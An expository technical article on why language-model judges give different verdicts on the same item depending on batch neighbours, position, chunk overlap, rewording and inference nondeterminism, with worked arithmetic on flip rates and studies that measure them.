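# How a Language Model's Verdict on the Same Item Changes Between Context Windows

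## How one item comes to be judged in several context windows

Companies, researchers and schools use large language models to judge text, for example to decide whether a comment is abusive, a student's answer is right, or a piece of code has a security hole. The model's *context window* is all the text it can read in one request. It often holds more than the text being judged, such as other comments, the rest of a document, or grades the model has just given. If the same text appears in a second window with different material around it, the verdict can change.

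In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe a school science question that asks how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance. The reference answer places the optimum inside the range. One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance," which the human grader marked CORRECT. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, gives the same grade with a probability of 0.97 when it grades the answer alone. Xie and Alanwar then placed the answer among 24 others. In one random batch, where it was fourteenth, the model graded it PARTIAL with a probability of 1.00. In a second, where it was fifteenth, the grade was again PARTIAL (0.85), and in a third, where it was eighth, the grade was CORRECT (1.00). Someone who saw only one of these outputs would have no reason to doubt it. Renaming the item labels did not change the grade, either alone or in the first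 batch, and neither did rewording the instruction in that batch.

In this example, the student's answer is the *item* and its grade is the *verdict*. The other 24 answers in the *batch* are the item's *neighbours*, and its place in the list is its *slot*. The batch's *membership* is the set of neighbours, regardless of order. *Single-item grading* gives each item its own prompt. Many systems also apply a threshold to the verdict to get a *decision*, such as pass or fail. If only CORRECT passes, this student passes when graded alone but fails in two of the three batches. The model cannot detect the contradiction because separate windows share no memory.

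### Three designs

People batch questions to save money. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and every request repeats the same instructions, often with a set of worked examples. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, put several questions into one prompt for the model to answer in order. One prompt asks how much money Ali has after a gift from Leila, then how many bolts of fibre a robe takes. They used twelve worked examples, so if an example and a question are about equally long, a question on its own takes 13 units of text, while six together take 18, or 3 each. They measured savings of up to five times, at roughly the same accuracy. They also suspected that a wrong early answer might spread errors to later ones in the batch.

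Larger windows did not weaken this motive for batching, because batching saves money whatever the window's size. Caching the instructions does weaken it, since Anthropic and OpenAI bill text that the model has already processed at a tenth of the normal input price or less on current models, as Xie and Alanwar note. If the instructions are 5,000 tokens long, a batch of 25 at full price uses 200 tokens of instructions per item, while an item judged alone with cached instructions costs the equivalent of 500. The batch therefore still saves the equivalent of 300 tokens per item, compared with 4,800 without a cache. A batched pipeline normally judges each item only once, so disagreement between verdicts tends to go unnoticed until someone reruns the job with the items in a new order.

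A document too long for a model's context window can be split into *chunks*. *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on an arrangement in which a *map step* runs the model on each chunk separately and a *reduce step* merges the results into one answer. If the results are still too long for the window, an intermediate stage compresses them. Many pipelines overlap neighbouring chunks so that a boundary does not cut a sentence off from its surroundings. Suppose each chunk has 1,000 words and shares its last 200 with the next one. A threat that begins at word 850 of a letter then appears in both the first and second chunks. The model judges it once after 849 words of lead-up and once after 49, and the two verdicts may conflict.

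Engineers sometimes split a document that would fit in the context window, because a model can handle a long text poorly even when it fits. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2-72B, which has a claimed context length of 128,000 tokens, on tasks whose inputs average more than 100,000. It scored 54.7 on its own and 66.0 with chunking. That model dates from 2024 and the limits have moved since, but engineers still restrict how much of the window they use. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), which describes how the internet-infrastructure company scans its own code, recommends keeping each AI agent below 25% of its window, on the grounds that a model starts to hallucinate as the window fills.

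Code review tools also repeat their reviews, because a single *pass*, one complete review in a fresh window, misses many bugs. Cloudflare estimates that a single run of its first audit tool found about half the bugs that several runs would have caught, mostly the simpler ones. Limited room in the window is only part of the cause, since repeat runs keep finding new bugs even under the 25% limit. *Bug bot efficiency*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, quotes the company's description of an early version of its reviewer, Bugbot. That version made eight parallel passes over a proposed change, each with the parts of the change in a random order. Its *combining rule*, the rule that turns several verdicts into one, was to drop any bug that only one pass had found.

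### How neighbours reach the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each from everything that stands before it in the window. Take a prompt that lists 25 answers and asks for 25 grades in order. When the model comes to the twelfth grade, the window already holds the instructions, all 25 answers and the eleven grades it has written. With *x* for the texts and *y*₁ to *y*₂₅ for the verdicts, the probability of the whole list is a product:

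p(*y*₁, …, *y*₂₅ | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) · p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · p(*y*₂₅ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*₂₄)

The neighbours' texts are part of *x*, so even the first verdict can depend on the other 24 answers. Each later verdict is also conditioned on the model's own earlier verdicts. A run of harsh grades at the start might lower the next grade, or raise it by contrast. The formula allows either effect. It also allows a model to have learned to ignore the other answers and its earlier verdicts, but nothing in the architecture forces it to. When Xie and Alanwar edited the texts and the earlier verdicts separately, each edit changed decisions. Both influences are also possible with chunks and review passes, since the window holds the surrounding paragraphs or files and any findings the model has already noted.

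### Counting flips

The *flip rate* between two conditions is the share of items that get different decisions. In an invented example, a model scores each of ten comments for harm from 0 to 4 in two different batches, and the system flags every comment that scores 2 or more.

| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in batch A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
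| Score in batch B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip | | yes | | | | yes | | | yes | |

Five scores change, but comments 5 and 8 stay on the same side of the threshold. Comments 2, 6 and 9 cross it, so the flip rate is 3 in 10. The number of flagged comments drops only from five to four.

If batches are random and the model flags an item in a share *p* of all the batches it could land in, its verdicts on that item in two independent batches differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% for an item the model flags half the time, 18% for one it flags nine times in ten, and zero for one it always or never flags. The expected flip rate is the average of this probability over the items.

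Xie and Alanwar call a grader *separable* if its verdict on each item stays the same regardless of which other items are in the batch, their order, and the item's own position. Apart from small numerical noise, the expected rate at which verdicts flip between random batches is zero exactly when the grader is separable. A separable grader can still be wrong, for example if it fails every student.

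A flip rate also needs something to stand next to, because some decisions change when nothing of substance has. Repeating the request, renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction are *baseline changes*, and only the flips beyond what they cause count against the neighbours. (In Xie and Alanwar's harm and grading tasks, new random batches flipped 11–22% of decisions for the five main models, well above every baseline.)

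### Context that ought to matter

A changed verdict is sometimes correct. "Great argument!" is praise, unless it answers someone who has just called the writer stupid. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured how often context changes whether people judge a comment toxic. They gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers, one of which also saw the preceding comment and the title of the discussion. The majority label differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine became toxic in context and four became harmless. Only three people per group judged each comment, so ordinary disagreement could account for some of the 13. The extra text did not improve the classifiers of the time.

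*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, explains that last result. It had 10,000 news comments rated again with the preceding comment in view, and 94.7% kept their label. "Keep the hell out" is an example of a comment that sounds hostile on its own, but in the previous comment someone had asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". This time context lowered the toxicity score more often than it raised it (24.3% of comments against 9.6%). Giving the previous comment to Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, clearly reduced its error only on comments whose human score had shifted by at least 0.2. Such comments are so rare that the improvement disappears in an average over all comments.

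Later results are mixed. *Context Matters (2025)* reports that four classifiers improved substantially on pairs of tweets and replies when they used features of the first tweet. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) placed posts about minority groups in conversations written by a language model. Human labels then moved towards toxic for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and towards harmless for posts about the other groups. Existing moderation tools averaged 63.6% accuracy on the whole dataset but 59.6% on the posts with conversations.

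Relevant context can move a model's verdicts in the opposite direction from people's. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured how many times likelier a reply is to be judged toxic when the comment above it is toxic, for both human raters and language models. The ratio was 2.48 for people who judged replies alone and 3.36 for people who also saw the comment above. For Claude Haiku 5.5, seeing that comment lowered the ratio from 1.46 to 1.24. With the comment in view, Haiku flagged 73% of the toxic replies to civil comments but only 69% of the toxic replies to toxic ones, as though a toxic comment made the reply below it look milder.

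The same is true of code. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 functions with real vulnerabilities and found none whose vulnerability could be identified from the function alone. One function uses a pointer from its caller without checking whether it is null, which is a bug only if some caller can pass a null pointer. *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put the share of functions that need outside evidence at 99 of 138, or 71.7%. Its judge was a language model that had been given a summary of the known defect, which may have made more functions look decidable on their own.

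Supplying the missing code sometimes settles whether a piece of code is safe. In an example from *VULPO (2025)*, Qwen3-4B calls a piece of kernel code safe when it sees only that code. A model that also sees the helper function the code calls can tell that the helper may return nothing when memory runs out. But *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages (2026)* found no consistent gain from adding callers and called functions. Three of its twelve comparisons were statistically significant, and all three favoured less context. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis (2026)* suggests a possible reason, which is that real surrounding code is full of error handling and unrelated logic that hide the few lines that matter. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions (2026)* takes a more cautious approach. It reports a function's flaw as potential,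 with an explanation, and leaves the question of whether the flaw is real to be settled by checking the surrounding code.

The 24 other answers in the student's batch should not affect the verdict, because whether the student's sentence agrees with the reference answer depends only on those two sentences. The science task came with a fixed reference answer and the other answers were picked by chance, so any dependence on them is arbitrary. Other tasks can differ. A teacher who grades on a curve could reasonably look at the rest of the pile, and neighbouring items might help to pin down a vague scale such as "harmful". One test is to swap the surroundings and ask whether someone who understood the task would then have a reason to change the verdict. If so, the relevant surroundings should be part of the item, so that a reply is judged together with the comment it answers, or a function with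 its callers. The verdict should then not depend on anything else.

### When two verdicts concern the same item

This counting assumes that one can tell when a model has judged the same item twice. That is easy in a batch because the text is identical, which software can also easily detect. Cursor (2026) describes how Bugbot recognises a change that a programmer has already had it review and skips the second review. This saves money, but it also means that nobody learns whether a second review would have produced the same verdict.

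A passage in two overlapping chunks has the same wording in both, but the text around it differs, so its two verdicts are only loosely comparable. If the passage contains a threat and only one chunk includes the sentence showing that it is quoted from a film, the verdicts should differ. If the system returns one verdict per chunk, a disagreement may come from the 800 words in each chunk that lie outside the overlap.

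Bug reports are especially hard to match between passes. One pass may report a missing length check in a parser and the next a crash on malformed input, and both may describe the same mistake. Cloudflare found that matching text or file paths was not enough. Its system first uses ordinary code to shortlist reports that share files, functions or rare words, and an AI agent then decides whether a single fix would close several of them. The measured disagreement between passes therefore depends on the agent's verdict too. If the matching is too strict, a bug that both passes found counts as two bugs, each missed by one pass, and the reviewer looks less consistent than it is. If the matching is too loose, two different bugs are merged and the passes seem to agree.

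## Why accuracy can stay the same while verdicts flip

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match a human label, so two runs can have the same accuracy while making mistakes on different items. Suppose a model grades 100 answers twice, alongside different answers each time, and makes 25 mistakes in each run, for an accuracy of 75% both times. If it gets the same 25 answers wrong in both runs, no decision has changed. If it gets 25 different answers wrong the second time, 50 decisions have changed.

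### Errors that two runs share

Let *e*_A and *e*_B be the shares of items that the model gets wrong in conditions A and B, and *e*_AB the share that it gets wrong in both. Xie and Alanwar show that the flip rate is

*F* = *e*_A + *e*_B − 2*e*_AB

A decision has only two possible values, so when two decisions on an item differ, exactly one of them matches the label. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The flips are therefore the errors that occur only in A plus the errors that occur only in B. With 25% errors in each condition, the overlap alone fixes the flip rate:

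| Wrong in both | Wrong only in A | Wrong only in B | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 6.25% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 37.5% |
| 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The third row shows what would happen if the errors in the two runs were independent. In real runs, the errors should overlap more than that, since some items are hard whichever other items are in the context window.

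The change in accuracy is the difference between the two middle columns, while the flip rate is their sum. If 10 right decisions in 100 become wrong and 8 wrong ones become right, accuracy falls by two points but 18 decisions have flipped. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, a 2021 paper on pairs of trained classifiers, gives the same upper limit on disagreement, the sum of the two error rates. Two perfect classifiers must agree on every item, but two imperfect ones may or may not, so their accuracy isn't enough to work out how often they disagree.

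Accuracy can stay almost the same while verdicts flip because the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can nearly cancel. A model usually has more right answers than wrong ones, so a random disturbance has more right answers to spoil, but the model also tends to be less sure of its wrong answers. Its two most likely options are then close together, and a small disturbance can swap them. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied this in compressed models. Accuracy mostly changed by 2% or less, while often 5% or more of the answers went from right to wrong or back. In one compressed version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. At those rates, a yes-or-no task with 72 right answers in 100 would lose 3.6 of them and gain 3.7. Changing the other items in the context window is a different disturbance from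 compression, but the same argument applies to any task where the model is least sure of the items it gets wrong.

Measures of ranking quality can also miss flips because they don't depend on the cut-off for flagging a comment. Xie and Alanwar use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If a batch lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but the comments just above the cut-off would lose their flags. Something like this happened to Gemma-4, a small open-weight model, which flagged 49% of the comments when it graded them alone and 31% in batches. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835.

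Search engines have the same problem when they keep every document above a certain score. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) compared five trained scorers that were almost tied on a standard measure of how well they ordered the top ten documents. When the same documents came in a new order, the overlap between the sets a scorer kept ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the scorer.

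### From one item to a flip rate

The identity gives the possible range of flip rates. Where a grader falls in that range depends on how each item's decisions vary between contexts. A context is the item's slot, its neighbours and their order. A separable grader gives an item the same verdict in every context. If a grader's verdicts vary but no score crosses the cut-off, its decisions are still separable. Flip rates test this weaker property, the separability of decisions.

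Suppose the model flags an item in a share *p* of its possible contexts. Given two independent contexts, the chance that it flags the item in the first but not the second is *p*(1 − *p*). The reverse is equally likely, so the two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), as in the previous section. This is 32% for *p* = 0.8 and about 2% for *p* = 0.99.

The average over items can hide a very uneven distribution. If 90 items in 100 have *p* = 0.99 and the other ten have *p* = 0.5, the expected flip rate is only 6.8%, but nearly three quarters of the flips come from the ten, for which either verdict is equally likely in any given batch.

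Other papers use different measures. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) uses self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree on an item. The equivalent for contexts is 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 68% at *p* = 0.8. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also reports a "flip rate", but defines it as the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one. At *p* = 0.8, that rate is 20% over many repeats, compared with 32% under the definition used here, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

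Comparing batches with each other can also miss a shift that they all share. If a model flags an item in 99% of batches but never when it judges the item alone, two batches agree on it 98% of the time, yet nearly every batch contradicts single-item grading. Frohmann and colleagues separate the two effects by splitting a score into its average over all orders and a remainder that depends on the order. They define the *width effect* as the gap between that average and the score the item gets alone. A flip rate between batches cannot measure this gap, so a test of batching also needs a comparison with single-item grading.

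### Why small shifts in score flip many decisions

Xie and Alanwar connect scores with decisions through a threshold model. It assumes that each item has a hidden score in each context and that the language model flags the item when this score exceeds a cut-off *h*. The hidden score is the item's own average plus a deviation that the context adds. The scores are scaled to have a total variance of 1 over all items and contexts, and *D* is the part of this variance that comes from the context. An item keeps the same average in two independent contexts but gets a new deviation in each, so its two scores have a correlation of 1 − *D*.

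If *D* is 0.01, the context typically moves a score by 0.1, the square root of 0.01. The items likely to flip are therefore those whose average score is within about 0.1 of the cut-off. An item whose average is 2 units above the cut-off will almost never cross it. Items are spread almost evenly over so narrow a band, so the number of flips is roughly proportional to the band's width, and therefore to the square root of the variance. If the variance quadruples, the number of flips roughly doubles.

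For a cut-off at the median, and scores that follow a normal distribution, a drawing gives the exact rate. Picture a round cloud of points, with one point for each item and pair of contexts. Two lines run through its centre at an angle *θ*, where cos *θ* = 1 − *D*. A point's position along the first line is its score in the first context, and its position along the second line is its score in the second. The decisions differ when one position is positive and the other negative. Those points fill two opposite wedges, each with angle *θ*, out of a full circle of 2π:

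flip rate = 2*θ*/2π = arccos(1 − *D*)/π ≈ √(2*D*)/π

The last step uses the approximation cos *θ* ≈ 1 − *θ*²/2, which holds for small angles. When the variance *D* rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10, *θ* rises from 0.142 to 0.451 and the flip rate rises from 4.5% to 14.4%, which is 3.2 times as high.

Fewer items lie near a cut-off that is away from the median, so the flip rate is lower there by a factor of about e^(−*h*²/2). With a context share of 1%, 2.0% of decisions flip when the cut-off flags 10% of items, compared with 4.5% when it is at the median. The lower rate is still worse for the people whose comments the model flags. Half of the flips are lost flags, so about one flagged comment in ten would lose its flag in the next context, compared with one in 22 at the median.

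Accuracy barely registers any of this. In an invented example, harmful and harmless comments have normally distributed scores with equal spread, the AUROC is 0.80 before the context adds anything, and the cut-off lies midway between the two groups. The model then gives these values:

| Context's share of the variance within each group | AUROC | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 72.4% | 0% |
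| 1% | 0.799 | 72.3% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 0.788 | 71.4% | 12.2% |

In the last row, one decision in eight depends on the batch, but accuracy has fallen by only one point. Accuracy measured on 500 comments has a standard error of about two points, so a developer would probably not notice the drop. Xie and Alanwar prove that, in general, when context accounts for a small share of the variance, the loss of AUROC is proportional to that share, while the flip rate is proportional to its square root.

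Some evidence suggests that flips gather near the cut-off. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They added irrelevant cues, such as a claim about what the majority prefers, and in most of their tests the verdicts that flipped were mainly ones the model had been unsure of. But a verdict that is confident in one context can still flip in another, as the student's answer about optimum conditions shows.

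### Separating order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes an item's slot, its neighbours and their order all at once. To find out how much each contributes to the flips, Xie and Alanwar change some of them and keep the rest the same. The flip rates here are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Change to the batch | What is new for the item | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Item keeps its slot, the others change places | order | 8% |
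| Whole batch in a new order | order, slot | 12% |
| Item keeps its slot among new neighbours | order, membership | 11% |
| New random batch | order, slot, membership | 14% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in membership, so membership by itself adds 14 − 12 = 2 points. The third and fourth rows differ only in the slot, which adds 14 − 11 = 3 points. Order accounts for 8 points. That leaves one point for the *interaction* of slot and membership, which appears only for particular combinations of the two. For example, the last slot might matter only in a batch full of abuse, where the model has already written many high scores.

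The subtraction works because half of each flip rate is the variance that remains in an item's decision when the unchanged factors are held fixed, averaged over the contexts. If slot, membership and order are independent, as they are in random batches, these variances split into non-negative parts that add up exactly. This holds for the decisions themselves, without assuming hidden scores or normal distributions.

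Subtracting the first row from the third, as Xie and Alanwar had planned before their runs, measures membership plus the interaction and gives 3 points in the example. Their first row also came from only five slots, including the first, where the model has not yet written any other verdict. Decisions there changed 4.0% of the time, compared with 9.9–11.8% in the other four. The first slot made up a fifth of the sample but only one twenty-fifth of a real batch, so they had to reduce its weight.

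There is also a choice of scale, because of the square root. Suppose order supplies half of a context variance of 0.10. At the median, a change of order alone then flips 10.1% of decisions and a completely new batch flips 14.4%. Order supplies half the variance but seems to cause 70% of the flips, simply because the first bit of variance flips the most decisions. For this reason Xie and Alanwar also split the variance of the hidden scores, which does require the threshold model. (Order was the largest part on both scales in their harm and grading tasks.)

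### Where the threshold model fails

The model assumes that an item's hidden scores in two contexts are jointly normal, which implies that context shifts every item's score by the same typical amount. A clear insult and an ambiguous joke would then be equally sensitive to their neighbours and differ only in how far their scores lie from the cut-off, which seems unlikely.

Xie and Alanwar tested the model on patterns they had not used to fit it. It predicted the share of items with mixed decisions across six batches, which ranged from 24.5% to 49.9%, with an average error of 0.4 percentage points. With fifteen batches per item and a new fit, the errors became systematic. The model predicted 1.8 points too few items with mixed decisions and 0.4 points too many flips between two majority votes of three batches each. Both errors would arise if more items flip occasionally, and fewer are evenly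 split, than the model predicts. Xie and Alanwar take the errors as a sign that the context matters more for some items than for others.

The hidden-score model also fits scales with several levels poorly. The context's share of the variance changed with the cut-off, whereas it would be the same at every cut-off if one hidden score lay behind all the levels. The largest share was 1.4 to 2.8 times the smallest on the five-level harm scale, depending on the language model, and 3.2 to 5.2 times the smallest on star ratings of reviews. An estimate of *D* for one cut-off should therefore not be reused for another.

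Another approach uses the probabilities that a judge gives to its possible verdicts. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) splits their log-odds into effects of the item, the judge and the condition, and lets judges differ in how strongly they respond to what the panel has in common. This keeps information that a yes-or-no decision leaves out, but it requires access to the probabilities.

This theory doesn't predict how often a particular grader will flip. The overlap of errors, each item's *p* and the context's share *D* have to be estimated by judging the same items in more than one context. Human labels are needed only to find out which of two conflicting decisions is right. The estimates also need a baseline for chance variation. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent identical requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times and measured a flip rate of 4.9% on one benchmark, even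 with the setting that controls random word choice at zero.

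## Repeating the same request: how much verdicts vary by chance

Ayyagari measured flips between identical requests, so neighbouring items and wording cannot have caused them. Most variation of this kind comes from deliberate randomness. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls the draw. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour the likelier tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the likeliest one. If a model gives the label "harmful" a probability of 0.8 for a comment, it flags that comment in about four runs out of five at temperature 1 and should flag it every time at temperature 0.

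### Agreement between runs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* used 29 questions with two answers each. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged which answer was better 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that question. This share varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10, but each model also had 8 questions (28%) where more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one. The paper concludes that the models were clearly not choosing at random overall.

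If flips were counted between two runs, the rate would be between 14% and 24%, ignoring ties and depending on how unevenly the noise is spread across questions. But the test was hard because the two answers to each question were deliberately close in quality. Their order also changed at random between trials, so a preference for whichever answer came first would look like noise. When the models scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, repeated scores typically differed from their average by 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other.

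Raw agreement can be high by chance when a model gives most items the same label. A model that labelled 95% of summaries "consistent" at random would agree with itself 90.5% of the time. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the study, three open-weight models each checked three times whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. With two labels, those values correspond to flip rates of at most 34%, 19% and 11%. Verdicts varied more when the models chose the better of two chatbot conversations. Even Qwen3-32B, the steadiest of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs.

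Haldar and Hockenmaier found that turning off the random draw, an apparent remedy for this variation, lowered agreement with the human labels. Each figure below is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Model | One run, on average | No random draw | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
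| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

A fixed verdict is about as accurate as one from a single random run, with losses under one point and no larger than the usual spread between runs. The loss is clearer against a majority vote, at 1.4 to 3 points. Repeating a fixed verdict gives the same answer each time, so voting can't improve it.

The amount of chance variation in verdicts differs between tasks. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated 11,513 papers from their abstracts three times at temperature 0.3. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of only 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. By contrast, two rounds of verdicts on legal citations in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) agreed almost perfectly, with a chance-corrected score of 0.95. Newer models can be consistent on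 ordinary test questions, but consistency can also depend on the interface. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4 Thinking's repeat agreement on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, was 97.6% through the programming interface and 90.7% through the chat interface.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the noise in *The Coin Flip Judge?* but did not eliminate it. The minority share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining noise to the servers, although the random order of the answers may account for some of it.

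Servers can cause flips because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was too small to register. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model computes its probabilities from many sums. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to the way servers process several users' requests together. The number of requests determines how the software splits up the sums, so a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one. This changes only the rounding, and no text leaks from one request into another.

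The change is tiny, but it can decide between two tokens that are almost tied, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". For a one-word verdict, rounding should matter only when two labels are nearly tied. When a model reasons at length before its verdict, rounding can change a word at many more points, and the changed reasoning may lead to a different verdict.

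Thinking Machines fixed this with routines that add numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. These routines are called *batch-invariant*, where "batch" means the server's group of requests, not the items in a prompt. With them, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, even with a faster version of one routine. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, now offers a batch-invariant mode. An earlier version of its documentation listed only recent NVIDIA chips as supported, but its *Batch Invariance* page now also lists older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel.

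### An audit of 52,988 requests

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had a language model read part of a worked arithmetic solution and estimate the probability that the final answer would be right. They ranked four solutions to each problem by these estimates, then repeated the measurement at temperature 0. The two rankings had a median correlation of 0.40, far below the minimum of 0.90 that Zhu and Zhang had set in advance.

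The 0.40 shows how easily near-ties change order, and is little guide to how often a clear-cut verdict would flip. The estimates typically moved by less than 0.01, but the smallest gap between two of them was typically 0.0000000003, so almost any disturbance could reorder them. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, which left little to rank. The 0.40 is also a median over 31 groups of solutions, because most of the 52,988 requests were for other parts of the audit.

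In a part of the audit closer to ordinary use, the model ranked ten candidates in each of 100 requests, and Zhu and Zhang sent exactly the same requests again a day later. The full ranking was the same in 78 cases and the top choice in 95, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates kept their order. The flip rate for the same replies is therefore 5% for a system that uses only the top choice and 22% for one that needs the whole ranking.

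In a follow-up, full rankings agreed 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days, so the day's wait did not cause the disagreement. Changing supplier did not help much either, as the medians for four commercial services ranged from 74% to 88%. The information returned with the replies did not show that rankings would vary. DeepSeek's service reported the same software build throughout, yet only 88% of its rankings matched.

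Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight model on their own server with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Among well-formed replies, 98.7% of the rankings agreed when the server was quiet, but only 89.3% agreed when the server was also handling eight other streams of requests. Both figures would have been 100% if the mode had worked as intended. The experiment covered one model on one machine, and the cause is still unknown, but the result is a good reason to test such a setting under realistic load before relying on it.

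### Rewording the instruction

Rewording a request without changing its meaning is a stricter baseline than repeating it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two equivalent instructions on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. With so few questions, this is only a rough indication.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models on 880 items, nearly all at temperature 0. One pair of instructions begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and both ask for YES or NO. Their *Judge Sensitivity Score* is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings, so the flip rate is one minus the score. They also repeated each request unchanged and subtracted the model's agreement with itself, to avoid attributing chance variation to the wording. This version replaces one they withdrew after review,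 in which the right answer always came first in comparisons and one instruction accidentally reversed the meaning of YES and NO.

Rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points when models rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points for checking facts, 4.5 for picking the response that people preferred and 3.4 for picking the more relevant passage. Models from the same company tend to react alike, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also treated each company's models as a group. In that analysis, only the losses for coherence and fact-checking clearly exceeded two points, their threshold for a difference that matters in practice. Much of the coherence loss comes from having five possible ratings. It fell to 7.4 points when the researchers counted only whether a rating was at least 4.

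The subtraction can be misleading when a model is noisy to begin with, as these coherence results show:

| Model | Agreement on repeat | Agreement after rewording | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 66.8% | 33.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | 5.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, called directly | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, in an agent program | 68.4% | 56.0% | 12.4 points |

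DeepSeek V4 Flash seems much less sensitive to wording than Llama 3 8B, yet its verdicts under the two wordings agree less often. This is because its verdicts agree less often even when the same request is repeated, which leaves less room for a change in wording to lower agreement. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded results with repeat agreement below 90% from their averages.

A little algebra shows what the subtraction measures. Suppose a model flags an item with probability *q*_A under wording A and *q*_B under wording B. Two runs, one under each wording, disagree with probability *q*_A(1 − *q*_B) + *q*_B(1 − *q*_A). Two runs under the same wording disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which has to be averaged over the two wordings. Subtracting that average from the disagreement between wordings leaves

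extra flips = (*q*_A − *q*_B)²

Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general form for any number of labels. Because the formula squares the difference between the two probabilities, a shift from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only one flip per hundred pairs of runs, even though the model now flags the item in 60 runs per hundred instead of 50. If the model always flags the item under one wording and never under the other, every pair of runs disagrees. The same formula holds when A and B are two context windows with different neighbouring items. Randomness in the model's verdicts can therefore obscure a real effect of the neighbouring items by pulling both probabilities towards 0.5.

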